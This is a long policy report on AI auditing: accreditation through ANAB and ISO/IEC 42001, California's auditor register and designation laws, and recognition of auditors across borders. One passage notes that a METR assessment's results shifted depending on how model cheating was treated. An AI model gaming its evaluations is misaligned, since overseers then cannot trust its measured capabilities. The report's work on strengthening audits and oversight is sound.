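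The European audits are harder to explain this way. The Digital Services Act clearly defined its coverage, required public reports, set rules on independence and let a regulator impose large fines, but auditors still avoided the hardest questions. This was partly because platforms chose their auditors and partly because the rules didn't define adequate risk management. The Gujarat trial suggests that stopping companies from choosing and paying their auditors would help with the first problem. But even under better rules, an independently chosen auditor would lack a way to judge a recommender system, because nobody has developed a test for one.

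The accounting firms were also more cautious than the law required. FTI criticised X's risk management under the same rules. X then replaced FTI, which gave other auditors a reason to stay cautious.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

Unlike the Gujarat trial, neither law included a comparison group, so researchers can't say how the companies would have behaved without audits or how much a better audit would have reduced harm.

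The New York audits are a poor model for frontier AI in other ways. New York auditors count common events, such as rejected applications, whereas a frontier auditor may have to judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The Illinois law would also be harder than New York's for developers to avoid by redefining their products, because it covers frontier developers on the basis of computing power and revenue.

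Europe's risk assessments are a closer match, but the accountants who audited them relied heavily on documents and sampling. An evaluator such as METR, which also tests models, might do better. The European reports cover products that anyone can use, so they contain no evidence on whether a legal duty would give auditors access to unreleased models or whether companies would redact the most dangerous findings.

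Some European problems could recur in Illinois. Auditors there will check developers against the developers' own safety plans, much as EY checked Facebook against Meta's 72-hour deadline. A developer that dislikes its first report could also hire a different auditor, as X did.

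## How auditors are accredited and supervised

When X replaced its auditor, the public had no simple way to tell whether the new one was better or worse. In older industries, accreditation bodies check auditors on behalf of people who can't judge them. A few now do this for AI, but they approve firms to certify how companies manage AI, which is a different task from judging what a model can do.

### One firm's route to accreditation

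An American firm that wants to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, can apply to the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which accredits certifiers in the United States. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes each step of the accreditation process.

The firm pays a non-refundable fee and submits evidence that it meets the main requirements for certifiers. It then applies for the standard it wants to use. ANAB checks that it has assessors who understand that standard, announces the application on its website, and accepts public comments for 30 days.

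Next, an assessor reads the firm's procedures to see whether they meet the accreditation requirements. The firm normally has 30 days to respond to any objections.

ANAB then assesses the firm's office, in person or by video. By this point the firm must have audited itself and taken at least one client from application to a draft certificate, although it can't yet issue accredited certificates. The assessors can therefore check whether the firm follows its procedures as well as whether it has written them down.

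In the witnessed audit, ANAB's assessors go with the firm's auditors to a client and watch them carry out a complete audit, with one assessor for each auditor. The assessors only observe, so they can't pursue a suspicious answer themselves. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch, the firm must take ANAB's symbol off that client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. The client can't avoid this by moving to another ANAB-accredited certifier.

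The firm must address every fault the assessors found before ANAB decides whether to accredit it. A subcommittee makes that decision, not the assessors. If the firm isn't accredited within a year of applying, ANAB may cancel the application.

Accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB normally assesses the firm's office every year and watches at least one audit a year for each standard. If it finds a major fault, meaning one that casts significant doubt on the firm's certificates, the firm has 30 days to submit a plan for fixing it and 60 days to prove that it has done so. ANAB immediately suspends a firm that misses the 30-day deadline.

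A suspended firm can't issue new accredited certificates, but it must keep checking the clients it has already certified. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the firm still hasn't fixed the problem, ANAB can begin to withdraw the accreditation after a hearing before three committee members. A firm that loses its accreditation must make every reasonable effort to withdraw its accredited certificates within 90 days. ANAB publishes the firm's name and the general reason.

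JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* describes much the same process in Australia and New Zealand, and stresses that documents alone aren't enough.

This process is demanding, but it has weaknesses. Certifiers pay ANAB's fees, so ANAB depends on the firms it checks, just as certifiers depend on the firms they check. ANAB also keeps its detailed findings confidential, so an insurer can look up whether a firm is accredited but not what the assessors criticised.

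ANAB also arranges assessments about 120 days in advance, so a witnessed audit shows only how well a firm can work when it knows an assessor is coming. In the Gujarat pollution trial, by contrast, the engineers who repeated auditors' readings arrived unannounced. ANAB reserves the right to make unscheduled office visits, but watching an audit requires the client's cooperation, which makes surprise difficult.

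### Which standard applies to whom

The accreditation body, the certifier and the certifier's client each have their own standard to meet. Laboratories and product certifiers have others.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB | How to assess and supervise certifiers, inspectors and laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Firms that certify management systems | How to audit an organisation's procedures competently, consistently and impartially |
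| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Extra requirements for auditing AI management, on top of 17021-1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk controls and continual improvement |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Firms that certify products, processes or services | How to decide whether something such as a toaster meets its requirements |
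| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | How to produce valid results, such as the temperature of the toaster's casing |

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). ANAB had started its AI programme in January 2024 (ANSI, *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*), so it ran the programme for the first 18 months without a published international standard written for AI certifiers. The programme's requirements now include 42006 and ANAB's own rule (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001*).

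### Who holds accreditation for AI

At least four national accreditation bodies have approved firms to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026, the British standards and certification company BSI announced that it was the first certifier to hold accreditation from ANAB, Britain's UKAS and the Dutch RvA (BSI, 2026). Canada's accreditation body approved its first AI certifier, MHM Advisory, in 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025).

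Three other firms have announced accreditation by ANAB: DEKRA (2025) in November 2025, DQS (2026) in February 2026 and ControlCase (2026) in August 2026. With BSI and MHM Advisory, that makes at least five. The total is almost certainly higher, because ANSI reported early on that 15 certifiers had applied to ANAB alone.

Accredited firms are probably a small part of the market. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports BSI's estimate that "hundreds of firms in the UK" offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. BSI's Mark Thirlwell warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it benefits from that warning, but customers do need some way to tell hundreds of firms apart.

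For frontier AI, the type of accreditation matters more than the number of firms. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* lists two kinds of accreditation for AI, for firms that certify management systems and for organisations that certify people, but none for laboratories that test AI models.

### An accredited firm and a biological-risk test

Suppose a frontier developer has tested whether its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and has concluded that the risk is acceptable. An insurer wants an independent opinion on that test, and the developer hires the small firm because ANAB has accredited it.

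The accreditation is good evidence that the firm can audit the process around the test. Its auditors can find out whether the developer put someone in charge of biological risk, ran the test before launch, recorded the result and sent it to the person who approved the release. They can also check whether anyone acted on an earlier warning. ANAB has watched the firm answer management questions like these.

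The insurer's question is about biology, and a good answer depends on whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge, whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of the model, and whether the pass mark is safe. ANAB's assessors didn't check whether anyone at the firm could judge these things. If the developer used a badly designed test and kept thorough records of it, the firm could correctly find that the developer followed its process.

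Hiring a virologist would improve the firm's opinion, but it still wouldn't be accredited, because ANAB approved the firm for a different task. To prevent confusion between the two tasks, ANAB's rules let a certified company use the accreditation symbol only on documents about its management system, and never on a product or in a way that suggests the product is certified. The developer therefore couldn't print the symbol beside its claim that the model is safe.

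Laboratory accreditation under 17025 would be closer to what the insurer needs, because it concerns a laboratory's ability to run tests and get valid results. But someone must first develop a sound test. An accreditation body could confirm that a laboratory runs a biology quiz the same way every time, even though the quiz might be a poor guide to whether the model helps people make weapons.

Shea Brown, the founder of BABL AI, says that recognised bodies have issued criteria for financial reporting, and auditors can presume the criteria they audit against are suitable. AI auditors mostly have to use criteria written for the particular job, so they must also judge whether those criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which requires a biologist if the test is biological.

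An insurer that sees the word "accredited" should therefore check the scope of the accreditation, which ANAB makes public. In this case the scope is AI management systems, so the insurer would need a second opinion.

### An oversight body that reads the files

Accreditation bodies mainly assess whether a firm can do good audits. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model most often proposed for AI, also inspects firms' completed audits in detail.

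An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before auditing a company listed in the United States. US law requires the board to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to review, read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm, bar an accountant from the work or revoke a firm's registration.

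If AI auditing had inspectors, they could reopen a finished audit of a developer, check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and punish an auditor who had signed without examining the evidence. This would address the weakness of witnessed audits, because a firm wouldn't know in advance which audits the inspectors would choose.

The PCAOB also shows how an oversight body can become too close to the firms it inspects. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. This risk could be greater in AI, because few people are qualified to inspect a frontier audit, and auditors and developers would want to hire them too.

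An AI version of the PCAOB would also take longer to set up. The PCAOB began with an established profession and adopted its existing auditing standards in 2003. An AI oversight body would have no equivalent standards to adopt, and without written standards, its inspectors couldn't easily show that an auditor had done something wrong.

The closest federal proposal was in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, the draft would have had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verifiers, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and suspend or revoke their licences. The analysis also quotes a June policy framework in which Anthropic suggested "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", though Anthropic's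 later draft bill included only a registration requirement.

### California regulates the auditors first

Illinois required audits without deciding who was fit to perform them, while California has started with the question of who is fit. Earlier versions of California's 2025 laws on frontier AI and companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, would have required independent audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the laws.

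Industry groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that establish part of such a framework.

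The first, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor doesn't have to pass a test to register, but it must give the state its name, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure, including the standards it uses.

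The rules for auditors once they are registered are stricter than the requirements for registering. Registered auditors can't audit their own work. The people on an audit can't seek a job with the company during the audit, and an auditor can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a significant role at that company in the work under audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have kept auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, they could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

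Each report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. This is one of the law's most useful requirements, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether an auditor found no problems or wasn't allowed to look. The audit team must also have the expertise the audit requires, so if the law covered the biological-risk job, a firm that took it without a biologist would be breaking the law.

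AB 1405 lets the state investigate after it receives a complaint but doesn't require routine inspections, so enforcement would depend on someone noticing a violation and reporting it. New York's enforcement of its hiring law had the same weakness. AB 1405 makes complaints more likely by protecting auditors' employees who report misconduct. After giving an auditor a chance to correct or contest a violation, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

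Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements on independence and reports by following their own profession's rules, which saves them from following two similar sets of rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, but its expertise is in accounting, and it may struggle to judge whether an accountant knew enough about AI.

The second law, SB 813, creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and proposed methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess.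 It must also set procedures for suspending designated organizations, including for lapses in cybersecurity.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. A developer might do so anyway, partly because a court can consider the audit if someone sues the developer over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and one for better practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise to cover everything from health care to cybersecurity. That was a reasonable objection to the commission's design, but legislators dropped the standards along with the commission. As a result, California will judge whether an auditor's methods are good without deciding how safe the audited system should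 be.

The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, but they have an interest in easy criteria. Including competitors may help stop one company from writing rules that suit only itself, but it won't help if they all want the same weak rule.

### Virginia's study

Virginia hasn't yet decided whether to regulate AI auditors. HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. The commission must consider the risks of AI systems used in the state, whether anyone can measure those risks, existing standards, how people test safeguards, other states' practices and the cost.

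The commission will study licensing only if it recommends a framework, in which case it would assess whether licensing is feasible and whether the state's information technology agency or another body could run it. The report was due on 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended, but the act doesn't commit legislators to one.

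Before designing a licence, Virginia is at least studying whether AI risks can be measured. But legislators gave the study $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single AAL-1 audit. That may pay for a good survey of existing work, but not for new research on how to measure those risks.

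### Credentials for individuals and private schemes

Professional bodies can certify individual auditors without waiting for a law. BABL AI reports that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, offers an AI auditing credential called AAIA. BABL AI also sells its own credential.

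Some of these certifiers are accredited themselves. TRECCERT announced that ANAB had accredited its certificates for people who lead ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ANAB used ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people.

Individual credentials work best as one requirement for approving a firm. They can show that someone has learned a body of knowledge, but not that the person's employer will allow enough time for the work or support them if they find a problem. No personal qualification would have stopped Arthur Andersen from removing its specialist from the Enron account.

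Companies can also create their own schemes. AIUC, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, created a standard for them called AIUC-1. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, describes a joint offering by AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The offering combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls in areas such as security. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agent.

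Quarterly tests suit products that change often, and the combination covers both the company's controls and the agent's behaviour. An insurer also has a financial reason to want accurate tests. But a private scheme has to attract customers, who may prefer one that is easier to pass. Retesting the agent is also no substitute for inspecting the auditor, because repeating poor tests won't reveal that they are poor.

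| Design | Entry test for auditors | Inspection of their work | Sanctions | Speed | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC accreditation | Document review, office assessment and witnessed audits | Yearly, usually by appointment | Public suspension or withdrawal | Already running; often up to a year for each firm | Certifiers pay the accreditation body |
| Oversight body like the PCAOB | Compulsory registration | Inspectors choose finished audits and read the files | Fines, bans and loss of registration | Slow; needs a law, standards and inspectors | Inspectors may want jobs at the firms they inspect |
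| California's register (AB 1405) | None beyond supplying information | After a complaint | Removal and referral to the attorney general | Opens by January 2029 | The accountants' own board handles complaints about accountants |
| California's designation (SB 813) | The state reviews qualifications and methods | Yearly reports; no inspections required | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 | AI companies help to shape the criteria |
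| Individual credentials | Usually an exam or training | Usually none | Loss of the credential | Already available | Organisations that sell credentials gain from easy exams |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | An accounting licence for the SOC 2 part | Accounting firms review one another; quarterly retests cover the product | Mainly loss of the product's certificate | Fast; needs no law | The scheme needs paying customers |

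Of these designs, a body like the PCAOB could do the most to deter bad audits, because it inspects finished work and can impose penalties that matter to a firm. It is also the hardest to build. California's designation could become a step towards one if the state later added inspections and required developers to use designated auditors.

### Britain starts with people

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered whether to begin professionalising AI assurance by setting requirements for the people who do the work, their methods or the firms that employ them. It chose to start with people because the technical standards it would need to certify methods or accredit firms were still immature.

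The plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, which could later support professional certification. Both are possible before experts agree on how to test a model. An auditor can promise to disclose conflicts of interest whatever test they use, and most people would agree that someone who audits a model's hacking ability should understand computer security.

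According to BABL AI, to support this plan the government committed £11 million through an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and convened a group of interested organisations to work on the code and the skills framework. By May 2026 it was also funding pilots. This is progress on preparation, but a voluntary code won't stop an incompetent firm from selling audits, and customers can't use a skills framework to compare firms until someone tests people against it.

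UKAS had already accredited BSI to certify AI management systems. This is consistent with the roadmap's reasoning, because UKAS has a settled standard for management procedures, ISO/IEC 42001, but no comparable standard exists for judging whether a model is dangerous.

Starting with credentials for individuals also affects who enters the profession. BABL AI quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, as wanting a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Individual credentials could help a biologist or a small non-profit enter the field, whereas a costly accreditation process favours firms that already have a compliance department.

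### The danger of approving methods too early

An accreditation body needs written requirements to check a firm against. Once firms have paid to meet them and customers have begun to ask for them, the firms have a reason to resist changing them, even if researchers find a better audit method. A new firm that uses the better method may lose work because it isn't accredited.

In METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon varied enormously depending on how cheating was treated. If an accredited method had required a single time horizon and fixed the treatment of cheating in advance, an auditor could have followed it perfectly and still reported a precise but misleading number.

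Temporary rules can also last a long time. The PCAOB called the standards it adopted in 2003 "interim", but it didn't replace some of the most basic ones until 2024. Financial auditing changed slowly enough for accountants to keep using the old standards, but AI tests can become too easy within a year.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, made this kind of objection to SB 813 in August 2026. It welcomed the removal of the commission and its standards, but said that a state framework for verification organisations "remains premature". BSA has an interest in delay because it represents companies that such organisations might assess, though its argument could still be right.

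Much of an auditor's job stays the same when the tests change. Auditors can still disclose conflicts of interest, keep records, report what they couldn't examine and refuse work they don't understand. Brown argues that accountants settled most questions about these duties long ago, and that people in AI should work on criteria and technical methods instead of inventing a new profession. His firm sells AI audits, which gives him a stake in the argument, but Europe's platform audits support it, because the auditors there had professional rules but lacked technical tests.

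Accreditation can also change as methods improve, provided somebody revises the standard in time. When a standard changes, ANAB gives certifiers a timetable for moving to the new version. If the changes are small, ANAB may accept a certifier's declaration that it has made them and check later.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Auditors are due to start work under the White House accord and the Illinois law before California's register has to open in 2029. If nobody supervises these auditors, their methods may still become fixed, because each auditor will tend to repeat what its first clients accepted. The audited companies would then have more influence over those methods than a public body would.

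BSA's warning therefore applies most strongly to tests such as the biological one, where approval now could give a weak method undeserved authority, and much less to auditors' conduct. A supervisor could enforce rules on conflicts of interest, records and disclosure now, and approve each test method later, for a limited period and only once there is good evidence that it works.

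## Recognising auditors across borders

A frontier developer may sell the same model in dozens of countries. If each country accepted only auditors it had approved itself, the developer would face dozens of similar audits, and the few people qualified to do them would spend their time repeating one another's work. In older industries, countries avoid this by relying on one another's assessors. This practice has begun to extend to AI, but so far it covers only certificates about management procedures.

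### How accreditation bodies vouch for one another

Suppose a laboratory in Hong Kong tests a toaster for a shop in Australia. The shop's owner can't judge the laboratory and has probably never heard of the accreditation body that approved it. But experts from other countries' accreditation bodies have examined that body against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. After passing this "peer evaluation", an accreditation body can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own. According to *FAQ / Information* from HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation service, its partners give the reports it endorses the same technical validity as their own.

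APAC, the Asia-Pacific association of accreditation bodies, runs one of these arrangements. Sixty-three of its 70 members have signed, and the arrangement doesn't cover accreditations by the other seven. Evaluators return to each signatory at least every four years, and a signatory loses its recognition while APAC has it suspended. APAC (2026) counted 222 evaluators and technical experts in September 2025.

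Peer evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because their own employers will later be evaluated by the same group of colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar reason when they tested each other's models. But accreditation bodies also have a reason to be strict, since one careless member can make foreign buyers doubt everyone's certificates.

Two world bodies used to link the regional arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certifiers. They agreed in 2019 to create a single organisation, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced them on 1 January 2026, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Results covered by the old arrangements are still recognised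 under the new one.

### Whether the arrangement covers AI

An accreditation body signs a recognition arrangement only for the kinds of work its peers have evaluated. Lithuania's entry in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) lists seven kinds, including testing, inspection and the certification of management systems. Management system certification also has a sub-scope for each standard, so a body recognised for food safety isn't automatically recognised for AI.

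AI management systems were probably still outside the world arrangement in the summer of 2026. IAF's *Annex 1*, which lists what the old arrangement covered at the end of 2024, doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Global ACI's new members kept the scopes they held at the end of 2025, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025). In the summer of 2026, *International Recognition*, published by ANAB, the American accreditation body, still listed no AI scope, although ANAB was already accrediting certifiers for 42001.

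The Asia-Pacific region is further ahead. By September 2025, APAC had endorsed ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management (APAC, 2025), and it now lists AI management among its scopes. But each accreditation body has to earn recognition for that scope separately, and ANAB doesn't list AI management among its Asia-Pacific scopes.

Adding a standard to the world arrangement is slow. Members first vote on it, as IAF (2025) describes for compliance management, and peers then evaluate each accreditation body. ISO published its compliance-management standard in 2021, but according to IAF's *GA Resolutions*, the Austrian, Italian and Greek bodies gained recognition for it only between the autumn meetings of 2024 and 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so a similar delay would put the first recognition for AI around the end of 2027.

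AI testing, by contrast, does not need its own sub-scope, because the arrangement covers accredited testing laboratories in general. Signatories should therefore already recognise a laboratory that a member has accredited to run a particular AI test. However, few AI tests are settled enough for an accreditation body to approve a laboratory to run them.

In the meantime, certifiers get AI accreditations country by country. BSI, for example, holds three national accreditations for the same AI standard, although European Accreditation promises "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!" in *Global ACI Recognition*. Certifiers sometimes hold several accreditations in established fields too, because customers like a familiar symbol, so this doesn't prove that recognition has failed. But until the world arrangement covers AI management, a certifier that wants to be sure of acceptance has good reason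 to apply for more than one accreditation.

### What the law accepts

Peer evaluation creates trust among accreditation bodies, but it doesn't oblige regulators or courts to accept anything. DAkkS (2026), Germany's accreditation body, explains that certificates gain mutual recognition only if a country's law refers to the arrangement or the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract.

Global ACI offers governments a model legal clause for accepting results from any assessor whose accreditation body has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. Within the EU, a 2008 regulation similarly requires national authorities to accept accreditations from any member state's accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation.

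Germany at first stayed out of Global ACI, partly because the organisation lacked legal force. DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board* reports the board's argument that membership made no economic sense because World Trade Organization (WTO) members didn't legally recognise the new body. European accreditation bodies then negotiated changes to Global ACI's rules, which seemed to avert what DAkkS's *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States* called a looming fragmentation of the system. DAkkS sent a letter of intent in December 2025 but was still an observer in April 2026, and the economics ministry had the final decision.

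Governments can also create legal recognition directly by signing a treaty called a mutual recognition agreement. The EU has agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, among others, and each covers listed kinds of product. Under the 1998 agreement with the United States, for example, an approved American laboratory can check telecoms equipment against European rules, and European authorities accept the result. The two sides can have different rules, because the laboratory applies those of the place where the product will be sold.

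Negotiators drew up these product lists long before the AI Act, and none of the original lists includes AI as a category. Adding it would be awkward for the EU and the United States because such agreements usually work in both directions. An American assessor could check a product against the AI Act, but Congress hasn't yet passed a comparable law for a European assessor to apply.

The AI Act allows for such agreements. The European Commission's *Article 39* lets an assessor from outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country and the assessor either meets the requirements for European notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Even a highly capable assessor is therefore ineligible if its country has no agreement with the EU. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* supports mutual recognition for competent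 assessors wherever they are based, in line with the EU's WTO commitments.

Even without a treaty, a foreign firm can set up a company in an EU member state and apply there, or work as a subcontractor to a European notified body, which remains responsible for the result. Subcontracting may be the quickest way for European assessors to get help from specialists abroad.

### One auditor in three countries

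Singapore began accrediting certifiers of AI management systems on 17 February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). Suppose one of these certifiers audits a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The developer sells its model in Germany as a chatbot, and a German company has built it into a face-recognition product. The auditor reaches four favourable conclusions.

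| Finding | In Singapore | In the United States | In Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's procedures meet ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certificate, though no general AI law requires one | Customers may accept it, but no law makes them | Customers may accept it, but it doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act |
| The developer followed its own safety plan | Useful to customers | Could satisfy the Illinois audit requirement from 2028 | No legal effect by itself |
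| The model gave no dangerous answers in a biological test | Outside the auditor's accreditation | Evidence for the developer's own risk assessment | Could count as an external evaluation under the Code of Practice |
| The face-recognition product meets the AI Act | No legal effect | No legal effect | Not valid where the law requires a notified body |

The certificate has the most formal backing of the findings, but it has little legal effect abroad. APAC's rules require each signatory to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent only within its own recognised scope. ANAB has no recognised scope for AI management, so it has no such duty towards the Singaporean certificate. DAkkS had no duty under the world arrangement either while it remained outside Global ACI. A German hospital could still give the certificate force by asking for it in a contract.

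The finding about the safety plan could matter more in Illinois, because the state requires auditors to show competence but doesn't require accreditation. The Singaporean firm would also have to meet the state's rules on independence and follow American auditing standards. From 2029, it would have to register in California to audit controls that California law requires.

In Germany, the biological test concerns the model itself, and the Commission's AI Office, not a German authority, supervises the model. The Code of Practice asks for qualified, independent evaluators but does not require them to be European. If the auditor employs good biologists, the AI Office could receive its report, even though Singapore accredited the firm only to judge management. The Office would still have to judge the quality of the test.

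If the law lets the face-recognition provider assess its own product, the provider could use the Singaporean audit as supporting evidence. If the law requires a notified body, the Singaporean auditor cannot act as one under Article 39 until the EU and Singapore have an agreement that covers the work.

Singapore and the United States have made such findings somewhat easier to compare. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to the corresponding parts of Singapore's AI Verify. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance for organisations, while AI Verify combines a checklist of procedures with software for testing AI systems. If the auditor has used AI Verify to check how the developer handles its data, the crosswalk shows which NIST recommendations the same evidence supports,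 so the developer doesn't have to assemble it twice.

But a crosswalk isn't a recognition agreement. NIST doesn't certify companies against its own framework, and neither framework sets a general threshold for acceptable safety. Two regulators could therefore agree on what an auditor had assessed and still disagree about whether the results were good enough.

### What a foreign auditor may see

A radio laboratory in Ohio can apply European rules because those rules are written down in detail. AI has few rules this detailed. A Canadian accreditation pilot described by IAF (2025) found that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and rules for sampling, as food safety and forestry already have. Standards writers are developing ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment for AI systems, with support from DAkkS. Until testable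 criteria exist, a country that recognises a foreign audit accepts the auditor's judgement of what counts as safe.

Secrecy is a bigger problem in auditing AI than in testing a product like a toaster, because a frontier auditor may need training records or model weights as well as the product itself. Even a developer that trusts an auditor may worry that the auditor's government could order the auditor to hand over the developer's files. Keeping the files on the developer's premises reduces that risk but leaves the auditor with less evidence to show its own regulator.

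Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A Singapore-based auditor might need a licence, depending on their nationality and the technology involved, and getting one could take longer than the developer was willing to delay a launch. Tests involving nuclear or biological weapons may also rely on classified information, which a foreign auditor usually can't see without a clearance. A cleared domestic team could run those tests and give the foreign auditor a short conclusion, but the auditor would then have to trust another government's team.

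Allies could probably agree to recognise each other's auditors, but rivals would have to worry that an auditor was a spy, or that the other side had shown the auditor a harmless model and hidden a dangerous one.

### How American inspectors got into China

The nearest precedent for recognising AI auditors across borders is a long dispute over financial auditors. Since 2002, US law has required the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused to let it inspect freely, citing sovereignty and the risk that audit files contained state secrets. More than 200 Chinese companies still sold shares to American investors using audits the PCAOB couldn't check. In April 2020 one of them, Luckin Coffee, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million in sales.

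That December, the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The law required US exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

In August 2022, the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let PCAOB inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete files and interview the auditors' staff. As concessions to China, the inspectors worked in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland and, according to China's securities regulator, Chinese officials would pass on the files and take part in the interviews. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had received full access. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it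 had examined, so the access was evidently good enough to find problems.

The threat of losing American investors by a known date best explains the settlement, since nearly two decades of negotiation without it had failed. It probably also helped that some of the most sensitive companies were leaving. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange.

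A government could make a similar threat to AI developers by closing its market to any company that refused inspection. This would work best on a developer that earns a lot there. It would have less effect on one that publishes its model's weights, because people could download the model anyway. A developer with a very secret project might also give up the market, as the five state-owned companies did, so that inspectors would see only the less dangerous models. Governments also have more reason to resist these inspections than inspections of financial audits, because a visitor to an AI laboratory might learn how to build the next model, while inspectors of financial audits mostly see records of past business.

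### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a permanent version of this pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's rules for civilian AI, and its enforcement of them, met an agreed standard. Each government would remain responsible for its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods that incorporated AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries the chips needed to train advanced models.

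Civil aviation shows how this could work. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the US regulator rates foreign regulators. In 2021 the US regulator downgraded Mexico's, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new routes to the United States until the rating was restored in 2023. The restriction gave the airlines a commercial reason to want a better regulator at home. An international organisation that certified national AI regulators in this way also wouldn't need to see any company's secrets.

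The best objection to cross-border recognition also comes from aviation. Other countries relied heavily on the US regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so a failure of US supervision put passengers at risk worldwide. After the two crashes, Europe's regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI scheme would need to give countries a similar right to do their own reviews, or the mistakes of a lax regulator in one certified country could spread to other countries.

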